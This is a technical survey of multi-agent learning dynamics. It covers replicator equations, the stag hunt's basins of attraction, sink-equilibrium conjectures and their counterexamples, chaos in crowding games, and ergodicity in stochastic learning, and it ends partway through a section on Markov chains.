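# Long-run outcomes of multi-agent learning: attractors, path dependence and the distribution of welfare

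## What does it mean to treat a society of learning agents as a dynamical system?

Multi-agent learning is the study of how several decision-makers adjust their behaviour at the same time, each in response to results that depend partly on what the others do. Examples include firms that revise their prices every week and computer programs that train by playing against one another. Each agent's improvement changes the conditions under which the others learn, so the group's behaviour can change in ways that no member intended. It may settle into a stable pattern or repeat a cycle indefinitely. Often the same group could settle into any of several stable patterns, and its members fare much better in some than in others.

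Researchers study such movement using the theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that describes how something changes over time under a fixed rule. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, trace the approach from evolutionary biology in the mid-1970s through economic theory in the 1990s to machine learning. Researchers write down everything that determines how the agents will behave and learn next, treat it as a single point in a space, and follow that point. Questions about the society's future then become questions about where the point ends up and how that depends on where it starts.

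### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of strategies. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses the following payoffs, with the row hunter's first in each cell.

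| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Hunt hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A strategy profile is one strategy for each agent. It is pure if no agent randomises and mixed if at least one chooses at random with fixed odds. The stag hunt has four pure profiles. Let x be the probability that the first hunter goes for the stag and y the probability that the second does. Every profile is then a point (x, y) in the unit square, with the pure profiles at the corners.

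A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy alone. Stag-stag is one, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 4 instead of 5. Hare-hare is another, since a hunter who switches to stag gets nothing instead of 2. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag earns 5y on average and hunting hare earns 4y + 2(1 − y), or 2 + 2y. The two are equal when y = 2/3, so neither hunter can gain by changing strategy.

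The definition of Nash equilibrium covers only whether agents have an incentive to leave a strategy profile once they are playing it. To explain how they reach that profile, one has to specify how they learn.

### States, learning rules and basins

A learning rule is the procedure an agent uses to change its strategy in response to experience. The state is everything that determines how all the agents will behave and learn next. If chance plays a part, the state determines only the probabilities of what happens next.

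Sometimes the agents' current strategies are enough to describe the system's state, but not always. Suppose two agents keep a running estimate of each action's value, and their odds of choosing one action over the other depend on the difference between the estimates. The first values stag at 5 and hare at 4, and the second values stag at 1 and hare at 0, so they hunt stag equally often. Now each hunts hare and earns 2. The first lowers its estimate of hare and becomes more likely to hunt stag, while the second raises its estimate and becomes less likely to. For learners of this kind, the state must include the value estimates as well.

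The same test applies to other cases. If agents condition their choices on what happened in the last round, the state must include their memory of that round. If fishermen draw on a common stock, it must include the number of fish left. If agents learn more slowly as they age, it must include their age. If the state omits such a variable, runs that appear to start from the same point can reach different outcomes, and an observer may attribute the difference to chance when the omitted variable caused it.

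A trajectory is the path that the state follows from a given start. A fixed point, or rest point, is a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged. An attractor is a smallest set of states to which all nearby states converge. More precisely, *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) calls a set attracting if it has a surrounding region that no trajectory leaves and from which every trajectory converges to the set. An attractor is then an attracting set with no smaller attracting set inside it. It may be a single fixed point, a cycle or something less regular. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it.

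### From multiplicative weights to the replicator equation

Much of the theory starts from a learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a weight for every strategy and plays each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round it multiplies each weight by exp(δu), where u is the payoff that the strategy earns against the others' current behaviour, and δ, the step size, sets how strongly the agent reacts. Write pᵢ for the probability of strategy i, uᵢ for its payoff, and ū for the agent's average payoff, the sum of pⱼuⱼ over all its strategies. One update gives

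new pᵢ = pᵢ exp(δuᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δuⱼ).

The weights have dropped out of this formula. They record the cumulative payoff of each strategy, but the new probabilities follow from the old ones and the current payoffs, so here the state really is the strategy profile and nothing more. When δ is small, exp(δu) is close to 1 + δu. The numerator becomes pᵢ(1 + δuᵢ) and the denominator 1 + δū. Dividing one by the other and discarding terms in δ² leaves

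new pᵢ − pᵢ ≈ δ pᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

Now divide by δ, count each round as an interval of length δ, and let δ shrink to zero. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the result is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

This is the replicator equation, and the motion it describes is called replicator dynamics. The probability of a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, working with a large population, derive the same equation from two other starting points: organisms that reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and people who copy others who are doing better. That agreement is a large part of why the equation has become the default model.

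Because pᵢ multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, a strategy with probability zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) therefore requires every strategy to start with positive probability. For the same reason, every pure profile is a fixed point, including those where agents would gain by switching strategies.

### The stag hunt in motion

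In the stag hunt the first hunter's advantage from stag over hare is 5y − (2 + 2y), or 3y − 2. The advantage of stag over the hunter's own average is 1 − x times that. The replicator equation, written once for each hunter, becomes

x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

Each hunter becomes more likely to hunt the stag when the other hunts it more than two-thirds of the time, and less likely otherwise. We can check the derivation by starting both hunters at a 0.7 probability of hunting the stag, with a step size of 0.1. The exact multiplicative-weights update raises this probability to 0.7021. The replicator equation gives a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021, which over a time of 0.1 also raises it to 0.7021.

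The system has five fixed points. Total welfare in the table is the sum of the two expected payoffs.

| Fixed point (x, y) | Total welfare | Nash equilibrium? | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both hunt stag | 10 | Yes | Converge to it |
| (0, 0), both hunt hare | 4 | Yes | Converge to it |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of each | 4 | No | Move away |
| (2/3, 2/3), mixed | 6.67 | Yes | Nearly all move away |

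The mixed point is unstable because if a small disturbance makes both hunters slightly more likely to hunt stag, each gives the other a reason to become more likely still, and the disturbance grows. A disturbance that makes one hunter more likely to hunt stag and the other equally less likely dies out, so some trajectories do reach the mixed point. These trajectories form a single curve across the square, and a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of lying on it.

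That curve is the border between the two basins. When the hunters start with equal probabilities of hunting stag, the border lies at 2/3. From (0.7, 0.7) they end up hunting stag together, and from (0.6, 0.6) they end up hunting hares. From an unequal start of (0.9, 0.5), they end up hunting stag because the second hunter's probability rises faster than the first's falls. From (0.9, 0.3) they end up hunting hares, even though the first hunter starts with the same strategy.

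The pair that ends with hares has responded sensibly to its own experience, yet it gets 4 when 10 was available. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that deployed AI systems face a similar problem. People, institutions and other algorithms adapt to a new system, several equilibria are usually possible, and these may differ sharply in welfare. The timing or scale of a deployment could determine which basin they all end up in, and leaving it may be difficult. The paper rejects the objection that competition will weed out uncooperative systems, because selection favours cooperation only under conditions such as repeated dealings between identifiable partners, which deployment often fails to provide. The argument is based on threshold models from social science and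 on examples such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level. These make the risk plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate the size of any basin.

### How far the small-step limit reaches

The replicator equation describes learners who take infinitely small steps and know what each strategy would earn on average. Real learners mostly see only the payoff of the action they took. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states a 1997 theorem of Börgers and Sarin for one such case, a simple rule called Cross learning. Under this rule, an agent raises the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the payoff received. As the step size goes to zero, with time rescaled to match, the random path of these learners converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite time interval.

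The theorem covers only a finite stretch of time, so it does not establish what happens in the long run. Even when the steps are very small, the effects of chance can accumulate, and the theorem leaves open how they will affect a learner that continues forever.

Large steps can keep a population from reaching equilibrium even when there is no randomness. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study a two-strategy game in which agents gain by avoiding the more crowded option. Under the replicator equation, the population always reaches the equilibrium if both options are in use at the start. The model of reproducing organisms also reaches it at every step size, but multiplicative weights reaches it only for step sizes up to a threshold. If the gains from leaving each option when it is crowded sum to 1, and the equilibrium puts 45% of the population on one option, the threshold is 2/(0.45 × 0.55), or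 about 8. The population moves chaotically when the step size is far enough above the threshold, unless the two gains are exactly equal.

In the stag hunt, hunters who both start with a probability above 2/3 of hunting stag reach stag-stag at any step size, since each update raises both probabilities. From other starting points, a large step can change the outcome. For example, the start at (0.9, 0.5) leads to stag-stag in the small-step limit. If both hunters instead update at once with a step size of 10, the first update moves them to about (0.06, 0.999) and the second to about (0.999, 0.00001), because each overreacts to the other's previous probability. After two more updates both probabilities are practically zero, and the pair hunts hares from then on. A step of 10 is extreme for payoffs of this size, but the example shows that the border between basins depends on the learning rule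 as well as the game.

### A game as a map from starting points to outcomes

Game theory has traditionally treated a game's Nash equilibria as its possible outcomes. Papadimitriou and Piliouras argued against this in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), using two very small games. The first is a coordination game that, like the stag hunt, has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. The agents essentially have to start at the mixed equilibrium to end there, so it hardly deserves to count as an outcome. The second is matching pennies, where one agent wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium is mixed, and replicator trajectories circle it without ever reaching it. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result, a 2023 proof that for some games no dynamics can both have the Nash equilibria as its fixed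 points and lead to them from every starting point.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose treating a game, once a learning rule is given, as a map from priors to outcome distributions. A prior is a probability distribution over starting states, from which the agents' first mixed profile is drawn. Each possible end state has a basin, the set of starting states from which learning leads to it. The probability of that end state in the outcome distribution is the probability the prior places on its basin. The old problem of which equilibrium to select then becomes a calculation.

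In the stag hunt, the map takes a prior that puts all its weight on (0.7, 0.7) to stag-stag with certainty. A prior that splits its weight evenly between (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6) leads to each of the two stable corners with probability one half, for an expected total welfare of 7. Neither prior gives the mixed equilibrium any probability, nor does any prior that spreads its weight smoothly over the square. Panageas and Piliouras had already described such a map in their earlier paper, for games in which learning always converges to a fixed point. The 2018 proposal extends it to games in which learning may not converge this way, by letting an end state be a set of profiles among which the agents keep moving. Hakim and colleagues have since given an efficient algorithm that computes the map exactly for priors confined to pure profiles. For other priors, they estimate the outcome distribution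 by sampling starting states and simulating.

The map removes the ambiguity about equilibria but requires two new inputs, both of which affect the result. The first is a prior over starting states. Panageas and Piliouras mostly assume a uniform one, reasoning that an outside observer knows nothing about the agents' initial beliefs, and under it hare-hare attracts about 74% of starting states. If the two hunters instead grew up in the same village and always start with the same probability of hunting stag, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, hare-hare attracts exactly two thirds. Neither assumption expresses ignorance better than the other, which suggests that a prior should come from evidence about how agents actually start, where such evidence exists.

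The second input is the learning rule, and changing it can remove an attractor as well as shift the border between basins. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) uses a replicator equation with an added term, of strength α, that pulls every agent back towards choosing at random, which can be thought of as forgetting. The strength of the response to payoffs is β, and when α is zero the equation reduces to the replicator. In the stag hunt, if α is a fifth of β, the good outcome survives almost intact, with both agents hunting stag about 99% of the time. If α equals β, the good outcome disappears and the prior makes no difference, because only one attractor remains, at which each agent hunts stag about one time in five and total welfare is about 4.2.

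Papadimitriou and Piliouras raise a further objection to their own approach: if everyone learns by a known rule, a clever agent can predict the others and profit by departing from it. They answer that such a departure is itself a new learning rule, to which a sufficiently general theory should also apply, and they conjecture that a very large class of rules leads to the same kind of end state. The objection has little force for agents who adapt mechanically, but it is serious for agents who model one another, because the state must then include each agent's beliefs about how the others learn. The square used for the stag hunt has too few dimensions to represent that state.

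## Which long-run patterns can learning settle into?

Under the replicator equation, every trajectory of the stag hunt converges to a fixed point. In other games, learners cycle, keep returning close to where they began without settling, or behave chaotically. Theorists want to predict the pattern from the payoff table without simulating the agents, and since 2023 they have learned a good deal about when they can.

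### Fixed points

Learners reliably reach fixed points in potential games. In these games, when one agent alone switches strategy, a single function of the strategy profile, called the potential, changes by exactly the amount that agent gains or loses. The stag hunt has a potential of 2 at hare-hare, 1 at stag-stag and 0 at the other two pure profiles. If one hunter leaves hare-hare for the stag, that hunter's payoff and the potential both drop from 2 to 0. If the partner then follows, the partner's payoff rises from 4 to 5 and the potential from 0 to 1.

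For mixed strategies, the expected potential is xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y). Replicator dynamics raise it at every state that is not a fixed point, so the hunters' strategies cannot cycle. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) note in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* that the same argument gives convergence to Nash equilibria in potential games under a broad range of learning rules. But welfare need not rise with the potential, which in this game is highest at hare-hare, the worse of the two stable outcomes.

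Coordination on a network also leads to fixed points, even when agents are forgetful and make mistakes. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, studies agents who play a two-action coordination game with each of their neighbours. Each agent keeps a score, called an attraction, for each action and chooses the action with the higher score more often. Three parameters set how sharply an agent's choices respond to the scores, how fast old scores fade, and how much weight the agent gives to what the action it didn't choose would have earned.

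Guo shows that play generally converges to a fixed point and cannot end in a limit cycle or chaos. When one agent leans further towards an action, its neighbours have more reason to lean that way too, which makes the system "cooperative" in the mathematical sense. Morris Hirsch showed in the 1980s that, under mild conditions, a cooperative system converges from almost every starting point.

The parameters still determine which fixed points exist. If agents respond weakly to their scores or forget quickly, Guo finds only one long-run pattern, in which everyone favours the risk-dominant action. This is the action that earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either one. In the stag hunt it is hare, which earns 3 against such an opponent, while stag earns 2.5. Agents that respond strongly to their scores or have long memories can settle into many patterns, sometimes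 more than the game has Nash equilibria.

### The cycle in Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a small game in which fictitious play, a natural way of learning, never reaches equilibrium. In fictitious play, each agent chooses the best response to how often the other has used each strategy so far. The game resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie is the worst result for both agents. In the version below, the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they tie.

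| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Paper** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Scissors** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A preference graph has one node for each pure strategy profile. An arrow connects two profiles that differ only in one agent's strategy. It points to the profile that agent prefers, or both ways if the agent is indifferent. The arrow's weight is the size of that agent's gain.

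Suppose the row agent plays rock and the column agent plays paper. The row agent is losing and gains 1 by switching to scissors. The column agent is then losing and gains 1 by switching to rock. With the row agent's choice written first, the arrows lead from rock-paper to scissors-paper, scissors-rock, paper-rock, paper-scissors, rock-scissors and back to rock-paper. Each of these six profiles has exactly one outgoing arrow, to the next. The three ties have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

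The game's only Nash equilibrium has both agents playing each strategy a third of the time. Under fictitious play, trajectories that start near it spiral away towards the six-profile loop. Trajectories of the replicator dynamics also approach the loop, but they slow down near each corner, which is a fixed point, and stay there longer on every lap. Such a loop of paths between unstable fixed points is called a heteroclinic cycle, and it differs from a limit cycle, where every lap takes the same time. The total payoff is 3 everywhere on Shapley's loop and 2 at the equilibrium, though measuring welfare on a cycle generally takes more care than this.

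### Recurrence and chaos

Matching pennies also has a loop in its preference graph, but the agents' behaviour is different. Let the winner get 1 and the loser −1, and let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of playing heads. Under replicator dynamics,

x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along each trajectory. A pair that starts at (0.7, 0.5) has a product of 0.0525, so it circles forever on the curve with that value. Pairs that start elsewhere usually follow different curves. No loop attracts its neighbours, so the only attractor is the whole square. Each agent's average strategy over time converges to the equilibrium, even though the current strategies never do.

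Motion is recurrent if almost every trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start. Abbadi and colleagues cite proofs of recurrence for harmonic games, a class that includes zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which every player uses every strategy. This recurrence depends on the small-step limit. From (0.7, 0.5), one multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the product from 0.0525 to 0.0524 and moves the pair to a slightly wider curve. Further updates move it outwards towards the edges of the square.

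Larger steps can produce chaos, as in the earlier game of avoiding the more crowded of two options. If a share x of the population uses the first option and the equilibrium share is b, the multiplicative-weights update is

new x = x / [x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))],

where a grows with both the step size and the number of agents. With b = 0.4 and a = 20, a population that starts at 0.30 moves to 0.76, 0.002, 0.87, 0.0006, 0.62 and 0.02. Everyone responds to the same crowding at once, and the population overshoots.

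Under a common definition from Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, a system is chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points where the trajectories from any two come arbitrarily close infinitely often, yet also keep moving apart by a distance that does not shrink to zero. Two populations that behave alike today may therefore behave quite differently later, then alike again. Chaos does not require large steps, and Biggar and Papadimitriou point to work by Sato and colleagues in 2002 that found it in the replicator dynamics itself.

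### Sink equilibria and the conjecture

Given this variety, it was not obvious that a game had only finitely many attractors. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed looking for them in the preference graph. A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. Shapley's loop is a sink equilibrium, and so is a single pure Nash equilibrium if every agent would lose by deviating from it. In matching pennies, all four profiles form a sink equilibrium. Every game has at least one, and a computer can find them in time almost linear in the size of the payoff table.

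Biggar and Shames stated the proposal as two conjectures in 2023. The weaker one was that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains exactly one sink equilibrium and every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. The stronger one was that the attractor is also exactly the sink equilibrium's "content", the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in the sink equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the content consists of the six edges that join successive profiles of the loop.

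They proved part of this, namely that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. Since different attractors cannot overlap, a game has finitely many attractors. The proof uses the fact that the replicator dynamics preserve volume in suitable coordinates, so they cannot squeeze a whole neighbourhood onto a set in the interior of the space of mixed profiles. An attractor must therefore reach the boundary, where some strategies have zero probability. These unused strategies do not affect the motion there, which follows the replicator dynamics of a smaller game, so the same argument applies again. Repeating it leads to a corner, which is a pure profile. Along the edges from that corner, the agents move in the direction of the arrows, so the attractor must contain every profile that the arrows reach from it, including a complete sink equilibrium.

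The full conjecture was known to hold for potential games and zero-sum games. If it had held for all games, a fast graph algorithm would have found the attractors of any game. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) showed that both versions are false.

### How a trajectory can escape

The counterexamples use a "local source", which is a profile in the content of a sink equilibrium. Within some smaller game that contains this profile and extends beyond the content, every agent would gain by switching from the profile to any other strategy in that game.

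The stag hunt shows how such a profile can let a trajectory leave the content of a sink equilibrium and not return. From the corner where one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, either hunter gains by switching. If one moves much faster than the other, they end up at stag-stag or hare-hare. But one trajectory leaves the corner along the border between the basins and ends at the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the stag hunt's four profiles are part of a larger game, and a sink equilibrium contains this corner and both coordinated profiles but not the fourth profile. The mixed equilibrium gives positive probability to the fourth profile, so it lies outside the content. The trajectory therefore starts next to the content and doesn't return to it, which disproves the stronger conjecture. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that any local source has the same effect.

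Disproving the weaker conjecture requires a path from one sink equilibrium to another. The three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. In profile *a* all players choose 0, and in profile *b* all choose 1. No sequence of profitable switches leads from *a* to *b*, because after one player switches, everyone gets 1, and any further switch would return the payoff to 0.

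Players who change their probabilities together can nevertheless travel that way. If each chooses 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation reduces to

w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is never negative. From just above 0 the players approach w = 1/2, and from just above 1/2 they continue to 1. An attractor that contains *a* must attract everything near *a*, so it must contain the midpoint and, by the same argument, *b*. The full game has extra strategies that place *a* in one sink equilibrium and *b* in another, and a single attractor contains both.

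Two-player games needed a longer construction because their arrows always provide a path from a source to a sink within the same small game. Biggar and Papadimitriou joined several small games so that trajectories run from one mixed fixed point to the next and finally into a second sink equilibrium. The resulting game has two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

The route in the three-player example requires unusual conditions. The players must give zero probability to the extra strategies, and unless all three start with exactly the same probability, trajectories near *a* in the small game almost always end where just one player has switched, which is still in the original sink equilibrium. The example shows that an attractor can be larger than the graph suggests, but not that ordinary learners would leave the sink equilibrium.

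### When a sink equilibrium does attract

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which the stronger conjecture holds in two-player games. Choosing two strategies for each player gives a group of four profiles. The condition applies to every such group in which exactly three profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. At the profile diagonally opposite the excluded one, the amounts each player would gain by switching alone to their other strategy in the group must sum to zero or less. If this is true for every such group, the sink equilibrium is pseudoconvex, and its content is an attractor.

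In Shapley's game, rock-rock is an excluded profile, and paper-scissors is one of the profiles opposite it. The row agent gains 1 if it switches from paper to rock, while the column agent loses 1 if it switches from scissors to rock. These changes sum to zero, as they do in every other case, so the loop is an attractor.

When the agents play almost entirely paper-scissors, the sum just calculated is the growth rate of the probability of rock-rock under replicator dynamics. That probability is the product of the two agents' probabilities of playing rock, so its growth rate is the sum of those probabilities' growth rates. If the sum is positive, the agents can drift towards a profile that neither could profitably reach alone; otherwise, they cannot start moving towards it.

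Checking every group of four is quick, and the condition covers potential games, zero-sum games and loops on which every switch brings the same gain, but not loops with unequal gains. To handle those, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, asked which periodic sequences of profiles are stable, for any number of players. A sequence is stable if learners starting anywhere in a whole region of states follow it and approach the same limiting pattern.

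In a continuous version of fictitious play, each agent keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and plays the strategy with the highest total. Between switches the totals grow at constant rates, so the effect of each switch is a matrix multiplication. Multiplying the matrices for one full cycle of a repeating sequence of switches gives a single matrix. If the sequence is stable, this matrix has a real eigenvalue that is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and its eigenvector describes agents who follow the sequence, with no negative time between switches. Conversely, if the matrix has such an eigenvalue and the times between switches are all strictly positive, the sequence is stable.

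In Shapley's game one can do the calculation without matrices. Suppose the row agent has just dropped paper for rock. During each of the next two stays, paper falls behind the agent's current best strategy by 1 per unit of time. During the third stay it falls behind by 2, and during the fourth it catches up by 1 until the agent returns to it. The fourth stay therefore lasts as long as the first two together plus twice the third. If each stay is k times as long as the one before, then

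k³ = 2k² + k + 1,

which gives k ≈ 2.55. A lap has six stays, so every stay is about 273 times as long as the corresponding one on the previous lap. Someone who watched for a limited period would probably see a single profile and could easily mistake it for an equilibrium.

The same calculation gives a different result for matching pennies, where every lap takes the same time and the matrix leaves the state unchanged. Learners who start anywhere in a region of states follow the four-profile loop, but each pair stays on its own path.

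Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sequence is stable under this form of fictitious play if and only if it is stable under replicator dynamics, because the two motions become nearly identical once the totals are large. The same test can therefore check whether a given sequence is stable under either one, in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the sequence. Finding a stable sequence may be much harder, especially since a sequence can visit the same profile several times in one cycle.

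A loop that is also a sink equilibrium is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the gains along it. One example comes from a three-player game due to James Jordan. The players sit in a ring, each chooses heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the player before, so at least one is always dissatisfied. All three players agree in two of the eight profiles, and the other six profiles form a loop. Earlier proofs that learners converge to this loop required particular payoffs, but the new theorem uses only the directions of the arrows.

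However, most stable cycles are not attractors. An attractor must draw in all nearby states, including those in which some strategies have zero probability, and many cycles fail this requirement only at those states. These cycles still attract a whole region of states in which every strategy is in use. A game's finite list of attractors can therefore omit patterns that real learners would reach.

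The definition also sometimes makes an attractor too large. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two strategies for one player and three for the other, where one of the three is always worse than another. Agents who start out using every strategy eventually abandon that strategy, yet the only attractor is the entire strategy space. Attractors are a good but incomplete guide to what learners will do.

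### What the ranking of payoffs leaves open

The preference graph's arrows show which outcomes each agent prefers, but not by how much. Abbadi and colleagues ask how far this ranking determines the long-run result. They study a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each agent adds up what every strategy would have earned, then chooses the mix of strategies that maximises this total minus a penalty for concentrating on a few. Replicator dynamics correspond to one choice of penalty.

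Some conclusions depend only on how each agent ranks the outcomes. If a set of states is stable under these rules, every strictly profitable switch from a pure profile in the set leads to another profile in the set. The converse holds when the set consists of all combinations of certain strategies for each agent. If no strictly profitable switch leads out of such a set, learners who start close enough will converge to it.

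The converse fails for sets of other shapes. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three agents, each with two strategies, in which seven of the eight profiles form a set that no arrow leaves. When two of the agents mix their strategies in roughly equal proportions, the third gains on average by moving in a direction that gives the eighth profile positive probability. Trajectories that start close to the set then drift away from it. The conjecture therefore fails even when every agent is using all its strategies, and under every rule in the family, not just the replicator equation.

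They also simulated four games with the same preference graph that differ in a single payoff entry. The trajectories converge to different parts of the strategy space and become more complicated from one game to the next. Two sets of numerical rewards that express the same intended ranking can therefore lead learning systems to behave differently. Even when the ranking determines the attractors, it doesn't determine their basins. If the payoff for hare-hare in the stag hunt rises from 2 to 3, every agent ranks the outcomes as before, but the mixed equilibrium moves from 2/3 to 3/4 and the basin of stag-stag shrinks.

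Abbadi and colleagues restore stability by using the sizes of the gains. For each profile inside the set and each profile outside it, they add up what each agent would gain by switching alone to its strategy in the outside profile. If none of these sums is positive and no arrow leaves the set, its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. This extends the idea behind pseudoconvexity to any number of agents. In Jordan's game, for example, every sum is either 0 or −2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has yet found a simple test on pure profiles that identifies all the stable sets.

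### How common is each pattern?

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023), mentioned earlier, implies that no learning rule converges to equilibrium from every starting point in every game. A rule could still reach equilibrium from most starting points, or in most of the games that people care about, so the theorem does not establish how often learning fails to settle.

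Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with randomly generated payoffs. Their agents use a version of experience-weighted learning that scores every action by what it would have earned. As in the previous section's stag hunt example, α measures how quickly agents forget and β how strongly they respond to payoffs, so a high α/β means a short effective memory. A third parameter, Γ, measures how closely the agents' interests align. It is −1 when their payoffs always sum to zero, 0 when their payoffs are uncorrelated, and positive when their payoffs tend to rise together.

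Agents with short memories converge to the same fixed point from every starting point. With long memories, the result depends on Γ. When the agents' interests tend to agree, there are many stable fixed points. When their interests conflict, Sanders and colleagues mostly find chaos, with limit cycles common near the boundaries between different kinds of behaviour. In one chaotic run, an action's probability varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

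Adding players makes a unique fixed point less likely. In the limit of very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculate where the fixed point loses its stability. For p players with uncorrelated payoffs, it does so when α/β falls below

√(e(p − 1)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and payoffs are suitably scaled. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. The area of the non-convergent region, measured over α/β and over values of Γ from −1 to 0, grows according to approximately the same formula. As the number of players increases without limit, agents with conflicting interests and any fixed memory length eventually end up in that region.

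Computing power limits the evidence for this. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹¹ payoffs, so the simulations stop at five players with four actions each. In those five-player simulations, the agents converged over a wider range of memory lengths than the formula predicts. The formula matched the simulations much better with two players and 50 actions. It probably predicts too little convergence when each agent has few actions.

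A result for games with many players and few actions points in the opposite direction. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every pure profile, some sequence of profitable switches leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. Abbadi and colleagues prove that, when such a game has no ties, its attractors under replicator dynamics are exactly its pure equilibria. They cite Johnston and colleagues, who show that, among random games with at least one pure equilibrium, the proportion that are weakly acyclic approaches 1 exponentially fast as players are added. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns the limit of many actions. The weakly acyclic result doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium or guarantee that every starting point leads to an attractor.

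Neither result is an estimate of how often societies fail to settle, because random payoffs lack the structure of real interactions. Guo's coordination networks converge with any number of agents, while crowding games with large learning steps can become chaotic with only two options. Together, the type of interaction, the length of memory and the size of the steps are a better guide to whether learning settles than the number of agents alone.

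*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests mathematically whether agents in the crowding game can avoid chaos by adjusting their step size. The agents compare how the two options have performed on average. They take smaller steps when one has been clearly better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the two have been about equal, to explore.

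This does not make the population settle in the long run. The average difference between the options tends to zero, so the step size approaches its highest value and the system behaves more and more like one with a large fixed step. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the system is Li–Yorke chaotic if the smallest permitted step is large enough and the equilibrium does not divide the population equally. The proof extends to other rules whose step size converges in a suitably uniform way to a sufficiently high value, but not to rules whose steps shrink to zero.

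The theorem proves that a chaotic set exists, but not that most populations end up in it. Trajectories may behave chaotically for a while and then settle into a regular cycle. In simulations with an equilibrium share of 0.4, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues found settings in which a periodic attractor and a chaotic one coexist. In one of these settings, a population that began with 20% on the first option reached the chaotic attractor when it adapted its step size. The same population settled into the periodic cycle when the step size was fixed from the start at the value that the adaptive rule eventually approaches.

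## When does history decide where a society of learners ends up?

In the deterministic stag hunt, the starting point alone determines which outcome a pair reaches. Chance also affects most learners, because they choose actions at random, see noisy payoffs and make mistakes. It can erase the influence of the starting point, or it can let a few early accidents determine the outcome permanently. Which of these happens depends on whether the system is ergodic.

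### One closed class or several

A Markov chain is a random process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A closed class is a set of states that the chain can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. A chain with finitely many states has at least one closed class, and with probability one it eventually enters one. After that, the fraction of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed number, which is the same for every starting state in the class.

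A chain with a single closed class is therefore ergodic, meaning that its long-run time averages are the same from every start and in almost every run. If it has several closed classes, the averages depend on which class the run enters.

Suppose two hunters always hunt the same animal. In each round, they switch from hare to stag with probability 0.01 and from stag to hare with probability 0.03. Wherever they start, they hunt hare in 75% of rounds in the long run, because switches in the two directions then balance (0.75 × 0.01 = 0.25 × 0.03). Their total welfare is 4 when they hunt hare and 10 when they hunt stag, so it averages 5.5. If they never switch, the Markov chain has two closed classes, and welfare stays at 4 or 10, depending on which animal they hunt first.

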